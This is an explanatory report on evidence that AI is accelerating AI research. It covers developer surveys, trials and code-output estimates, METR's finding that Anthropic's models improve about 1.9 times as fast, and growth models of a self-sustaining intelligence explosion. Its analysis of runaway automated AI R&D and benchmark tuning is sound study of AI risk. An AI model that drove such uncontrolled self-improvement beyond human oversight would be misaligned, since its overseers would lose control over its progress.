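Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can include people who would never give up their AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The survey also asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work. One was how many copies of the respondent without AI a team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

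Task selection can produce a gap like this. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, the speed-up for the week is 3.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But if the website is of little use, AI has hardly changed the value of the week's work.

METR doubts even the answers about value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed an uplift of at least 10 on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

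Looking back a year later, respondents also estimated that their uplift in March 2025 had been 1.3. Developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was close to that, but it was measured at 0.84. Although the two groups did different work, the comparison is a reason not to treat agreement between surveys as confirmation that their estimates are accurate.

Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most tasks they took on only because they had AI, if they read the question carefully. Anthropic suspects that many did not, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. It expects the true figure was "somewhat lower" but finds it plausible that many of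 its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the poll mostly captures "vibes" and does not correspond to any particular definition of uplift. METR (2026) similarly found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

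By October 2026 the reported gains were much larger. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, which METR cited in November, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. An average is harder to interpret than the median from March, because a few extreme answers can raise it. If nine people answered 4 and one answered 84, the average would be 12. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the top of the range, not the average.

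METR called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. METR itself estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, far less than 12 times.

### Working backwards from the amount of code

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses this to estimate uplift without asking anyone how they feel. He assumes that the value of a researcher's work is

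value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, then

uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83. Under the same assumptions, the researcher still spends half the time coding but writes eight times as much code per hour. The uplift is then 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78, on old tasks, as in Amdahl's law, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 8, or 4.5, on new tasks. The poll's answer of 4 is closest to the uplift on new tasks. That would make sense if people compared how long their current work takes with how long it would have taken by hand, despite the wording of the question.

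The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa shows that the estimated uplift barely changes if this assumption is somewhat wrong. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to that work. Coding must then be about 23 times faster for code output to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend 83% of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times faster at it, and the uplift is 2.91.

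The uplift is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5 because most people he asks find that reasonable. If it were only 0.3, the uplift would be 1.87 (8^0.3).

Longer code can also inflate M. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1. A more detailed calculation, in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 after the same correction.

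The estimate leaves out some uplift because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times faster, the simple result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, an uplift of 2 to 3 seems more credible than 4, but that range depends on a guess about how researchers used to spend their time.

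### Finished output in ordinary software work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

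Not all of this increase came from AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level led developers to produce 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. The effect grew slowly, and in a month-by-month comparison, output was about 1.5 times as high after three months of use and 2 times as high after nine.

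The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the project mattered more than the developer's seniority. AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial also used mature projects, which may partly explain why its developers gained nothing.

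Reviewers had to handle the extra code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years.

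Writing more code does not always lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. At 180%, developers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release (2.8/1.3). Some of the extra coding may have made each release better.

Neither study measures AI development directly. The company in He and colleagues' study makes customer-support software, and its developers can usually test a change without using thousands of chips for a week. An AI research team can merge twice as many pull requests without learning anything that improves the next model, or make an important discovery with a few lines of code. The studies are more useful as a warning about how much of a gain in writing code can disappear before a product is finished.

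### How each kind of evidence goes wrong

The methods have different weaknesses, and most of them push the estimate in a predictable direction.

| Method | Typical error | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Keen AI users stay away and developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most | Too low |
| Survey | People misjudge their own speed and count work they would not otherwise have done | Too high |
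| Logs of code or pull requests | Low-value work counts as much as important work | Too high |
| Natural experiment | People choose when to start using AI, and other things change at the same time | Either |

A natural experiment compares people whose access to AI or use of it changed for reasons outside the researchers' control. The study by He and colleagues comes close to one, but its developers chose when to start using AI, so the estimate is too high if they also began to work harder that month. Averaged over all the months after a developer started, the gain was 42% in the simplest comparison. Two methods that compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet started estimated the gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods are too strict and remove some of AI's real effect, because they treat the company's steep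 rise in output in early 2026 as a general trend, when AI may have caused much of it.

Errors in opposite directions can't simply cancel out, because the methods rarely study the same people. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with an experiment on the same developers, its own 2025 trial. An AI company could repeat that comparison with its own researchers. For its next survey, METR suggests asking what people would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them at random. If the company also recorded what people produced with and without the tools, it would have a small version of the ideal experiment.

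## Whether AI models are improving faster because of AI

Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily make their company's models improve twice as fast. Acceleration is the current rate of improvement in the models' measured capabilities divided by an earlier rate. Crediting AI with an acceleration requires ruling out other causes, such as more chips or more staff.

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed public attempt to determine whether AI is speeding up model improvement at an AI company. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase is probably due to AI.

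### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. They also held about 15 interviews, which did not cover particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

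Those models matter because a company can use a new model for its own research while the public still has the previous one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026. For a model that the company never released, the date when most employees got access is comparable to a public release date.

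The redactions mentioned earlier removed much of METR's full, roughly 100-page report, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders therefore have less evidence about the causes of the acceleration than about its size.

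METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### The rate before and after October 2025

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

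The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of combining tests. Suppose one model raises the score on an easy test from 95% to 98%, and the next raises the score on a hard test from 5% to 20%. The number of index points each step is worth depends on an assumption about how much harder the second test is. Brinsa reports that changing METR's assumption about how difficulty is distributed gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

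| METR's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other choices of method |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | The team's overall judgement |

If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so the benchmark scores alone don't settle the question. The overall judgement of about 2 also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most but not all of the project's staff agree with that judgement.

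### A lasting change or a single jump

A single unusually good model can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year, and one advance adds an extra 5. The models gain 15 points in the year of the advance, an apparent acceleration of 1.5 times, but gain 10 again the next year.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took the model's jump on the index as a sign of much faster progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed more ordinary explanations. The score could be a fluke, and one model barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also lagged on the index before, so it may have just caught up. Or it may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat every few months. Mythos cost about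 five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger.

METR could test these explanations better because it had scores for later, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that one could argue from the public models alone that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at an unchanged rate. The unreleased models make that argument much weaker because their scores continued the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

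The later models still cover a short period. Anthropic finished training Model 4 about six months after it announced Mythos Preview, and three models developed within a few months can all benefit from the same lucky advance. Another year of scores would be far more convincing.

### Why more training compute does not explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could have kept adding compute without causing an acceleration. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra chips may add about the same number of points each year. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster after October 2025 than before, and METR ruled that out using its data on training compute.

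METR's evidence on this point is much better than Todd's because METR saw internal figures, while Todd had to guess at compute from the price of Mythos. The figures are not public, so readers cannot check them.

If compute growth did not cause the acceleration, gains from other inputs must have sped up more than the models' total gains did. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, 5 from extra compute and 5 from better methods and data. They now gain 19. If compute still contributes 5, everything else contributes 14, or 2.8 times as much as before. METR regards a large acceleration as surprising for this reason and because research tends to bring diminishing returns.

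Developers use chips to run experiments as well as to train models. More chips for experiments would let researchers test more ideas, which could speed up progress without larger training runs.

### Hiring, new methods and a slow start

A similar acceleration has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. At that time, Claude wrote only a tiny share of Anthropic's code. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A new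 training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR found.

METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is reasonable for a breakthrough or new data, whose benefits eventually run out, but weaker for hiring, since people who joined in late 2025 are still producing ideas a year later. One Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also had data on staff numbers, and it still attributed most of the current rate to AI.

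The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting period. METR warns that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. The current rate of 19 points a year is 1.9 times a starting rate of 10, but less than 1.5 times the company's normal rate if that was 13. Moving the break date can also change the estimate, because any slow months just before October 2025 lower the earlier rate.

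### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. If the rate of improvement is now 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate.

METR reached this view partly by ruling out other explanations and partly from what staff told it about their work. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that AI now lets them try many more. The timing also fits, since METR thinks AI's contribution has grown while the acceleration has continued. But a company that hires people and adopts better tools in the same months can't easily separate their effects, and most of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations is redacted.

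According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This makes it less likely that METR read its own expectations into ambiguous data. Thezvi had already expected faster progress and changed his view only slightly.

AI can cause most of the acceleration without doing any research alone. For example, a researcher who used to test two ideas a week might now test five because an agent writes the code for each one. The researcher thought of all five, but three would have gone untested without AI. This is roughly how Anthropic's staff described their work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.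 Researchers did see early signs that it might soon.

### A twelvefold uplift and a 1.9-fold acceleration

The uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October, even if it were accurate, would be consistent with an acceleration of 1.9, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments, and quick experiments can still fail.

Amdahl's law shows how a large gain for individuals can shrink. Suppose part of the process of improving models now runs 12 times faster and the rest runs at its old speed. The whole process runs about 1.9 times faster if the accelerated part used to take 52% of the time:

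1 / (0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9

If the 52% of the process that AI speeds up took no time, the whole process would still run only about 2.1 times faster. The 52% is illustrative, because nobody has measured it. Other combinations give the same answer. For example, if the staff exaggerated and their true uplift was 3, AI would have to speed up about 71% of the process.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If it does, a large increase in the work researchers do each month could produce a smaller increase in progress.

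### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic uses its own definition of a large acceleration in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) summarises the definition's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

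Anthropic compares the current rate of improvement with its fastest earlier stretch, while METR compares it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic averaged 10 points a year over that period but once sustained 12, a current rate of 19 would be 1.9 times METR's baseline and less than 1.6 times Anthropic's. However, an expected faster rate is enough to meet Anthropic's test, even if no model has shown it yet.

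In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the company's overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

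The figures of 1.97 and 1.9 hardly conflict, since both are below 2. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how to present a figure so close to 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. By September, Anthropic's estimate, published in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5.

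Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days after her post, Anthropic told investors that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the one to investors was about the company's research rather than a single model.

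Anthropic's announcement is therefore weak confirmation of METR's figure, because it shows that the company expects a doubling but adds no new measurement. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### The rest of the industry

It isn't clear that the best public models are improving faster, as they should be if AI were speeding up development everywhere. In Epoch AI's data to the start of September 2026, the best score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate was about 15 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which ended in December 2025.

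The steady public trend is consistent with METR's result for Anthropic, because the public index leaves out unreleased models and follows whichever company is ahead at the time. A company that starts behind can improve much faster than the leaders for a while without changing the best score. But the public trend is evidence against applying the figure of 1.9 to other companies, and METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

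Companies can tune their models to the tests by training them on similar tasks. A constant amount of tuning raises every score without changing the rate of improvement. It creates a false acceleration only if a company does more of it over time, which could easily happen now that agents can build training tasks in large numbers. AI would then be a cause of the rising scores, but the models would have improved less at other work. METR lists the index's focus on easily checked tasks as a reason its estimate may be too high. It also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

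As described earlier, Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's agents improved more slowly in everyday research than popular forecasts implied. This doesn't contradict METR's findings, since he looked at another company's agents on the tasks its researchers gave them, and those tasks may have become harder. But it suggests that scores on well-specified tests can rise faster than agents' reliability in everyday research.

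A study like METR's of a second company would need scores for unreleased models, consistent dates, and figures on compute and hiring. If OpenAI or Google adopted agents at a different time from Anthropic, such a study could also show whether the acceleration came after the adoption of agents.

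## Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, but the company has also kept hiring people and adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep speeding up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Better software speeds up progress by giving a company more and better AI researchers, but progress also slows as each further improvement becomes harder to find.

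### The growth model

Economists often describe these effects with an equation based on Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation. Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing needed for the same result, and let R be its research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes the return to doing more research at once. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8), perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve halves each time A doubles.

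If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β.

With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15% (2^0.2 = 1.149), so the next doubling takes 13% less time. With λ at 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, so the next takes 15% more time. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 6 years with λ at 1.2 and 20 years with λ at 0.8. The tenth doubling takes three and a half months in the first case and three and a half years in the second.

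Taken literally, the first case leads to infinite software quality in under eight years. That can't happen, because chips have physical limits and λ would eventually have to fall below β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, and that the time each loop takes matters a great deal. If training each new model takes three months, only four models can build on one another in a year, however good they are. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the factor of improvement rose with each new model.

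The assumption that R rises in proportion to A is also doubtful. It holds if better software lets the same AI researcher run on less compute. If better software makes the researcher more capable, the growth in R depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, which nobody has measured.

### Estimates of research returns

Forethought, a research organisation, made the case for a software-driven acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). The paper considers AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to refining the finished model. Each system would develop a better successor, which would then do the same. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), software includes training algorithms, post-training improvements and better ways of using computing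 at run time. A company can use software improvements almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to reach a data centre.

The argument depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call r. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady progress. If a field has to triple its research effort every year to keep tripling its efficiency, r is 1.

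Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for Epoch AI in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In September 2026, 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, used those estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper averages the three areas to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

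This result assumes full automation, constant returns and no shortage of compute or data. It is also very sensitive to r. With β at 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about nine months if r were 1.9 and about 31 months if it were 1.2. The 90% ranges for r in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data in the first two are compatible with progress that fades.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect some duplicated work to keep it below twice as fast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ can't be above 1. The high estimate may partly reflect computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if extra chips produced some of the progress attributed to extra researchers,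 r is too high for a company with a fixed number of chips.

Other errors could make r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements after pre-training, such as better tools for agents. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

If OpenAI's models became as good as its researchers, the company would no longer be short of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If expert-level models cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. But those researchers would also need chips for their experiments,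 and OpenAI would have no more chips than before.

Whitfill and Wu extend the growth model so that research effort depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example through better-designed experiments. If σ is below 1, researchers soon run out of useful work to do while they wait for results.

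The table shows what happens when a company has 100 times as much labour and the same compute, assuming the two inputs start out equally important. The last column gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for runaway growth, written with the λ and β used above. The share γ is the weight of compute in research.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Condition for growth to speed up |
|---|---|---|
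| 2 | 30 times | λ > β |
| 1 | 10 times | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| 0.5 | 2 times | β < 0 |

In the last row, even infinite labour could only double research effort. Growth would speed up only if β were negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI. In the middle row, growth would fade if compute had a weight of more than 28%, assuming Epoch AI's average estimates applied to labour and compute together.

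Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies' use of compute changed as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. They got a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If this estimate is right, AI labour could replace compute well enough for the loop to continue.

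They then re-estimated σ with the number of large experiments as the second input, because researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, and those now take far more compute to train. If a company has ten times as much compute for research but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more large experiments than before. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest model by the same factor. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

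The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ. But if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes companies could always run the same number of large experiments.

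Small experiments could relieve the shortage, since Microsoft's researchers already judge new designs on a ladder of small models. But a fixed ability to learn from small models doesn't change the conditions in the table. To change them, agents would have to keep getting better at predicting from small models how an idea will work at full size. Microsoft's experience with data mixtures shows that such predictions can fail.

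METR's study offers some indirect evidence. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this statement. Anthropic was also still adding compute, so a shortage that would appear with a fixed number of chips might not have shown up yet.

### The strength of the loop today

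The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people do much of the work. In their main loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms. In a second loop, algorithms affect later algorithms directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. Economic loops also exist, in which better models earn more money and the company spends it on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave these out of their calculation, mainly for simplicity and because the larger ones are slower.

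The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is the r of the previous sections. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third number is 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index (6.5 × ln 2). The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double the company's research effort, which is a continuous rate of about 15% more effort per point.

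Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported producing four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only 48%, and the gains would fade without more people and chips.

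The fourfold gain is the least reliable number here. It comes from a poll that probably overstates the gain. The poll also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. And it measured how much more people produce, although research effort also includes compute for experiments. The growth rates are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold, for pre-training small models, to tenfold, for all stages of training together. They also assume that research effort still triples yearly, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

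The table applies their formula to other plausible inputs. The first row is their own case, and all rows assume that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |

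The answer changes from no to yes if the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's own estimate of their gains are both right. That seems unlikely, but both numbers are poorly measured, so the conclusion is not very secure. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The gain per point may also have changed recently in a way that the average since February 2025 doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Staff at Anthropic reported that their uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the internal model they used in October. If research effort really doubled, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. METR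 considers those reports very weak evidence, but a better measurement of this step would be more informative than the two-year average.

Even a loop above the threshold can stop. Suppose training spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI improved the first process until it needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress might accelerate for a year and then slow once most of the remaining gains are in the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it where results are easy to check, such as in work on kernels. They also warn that models might become much better at AI research without improving as fast at other work, because data for that work are harder to get.

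### Naam's sceptical estimate

In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' own case, it would need to be only about 1.8 times as strong.

Different estimates of how much AI helps research can explain much of a gap this large. In METR's survey of technical workers, median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2. With those estimates, the formula above implies that the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range. This gives anyone who distrusts the poll of Anthropic's staff a reason to take his estimate seriously. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

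Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his other reasons: OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research, diminishing returns meant that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money, and there was no sign yet that progress had sped up. METR's study has since weakened the last reason, at least for Anthropic. The argument about diminishing returns has more support, as the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

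Ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out self-sustaining gains, since β can be positive and still smaller than λ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in reply that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He thinks persistence and a large supply of easy discoveries could help them make a lot of progress in AI research too. But testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for a week, far more computing than checking a proof.

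Chan and colleagues are less sceptical than Naam. They conclude that the gains from AI have not reached the threshold but that those from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the joint paper adds the judgement of well-informed people but no separate measurement. The same few researchers have produced much of the evidence in this debate. Whitfill worked on Epoch AI's estimates of r, the study of compute and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The researchers who wrote Forethought's report also helped write the joint paper.

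### The AI Futures Project's revision

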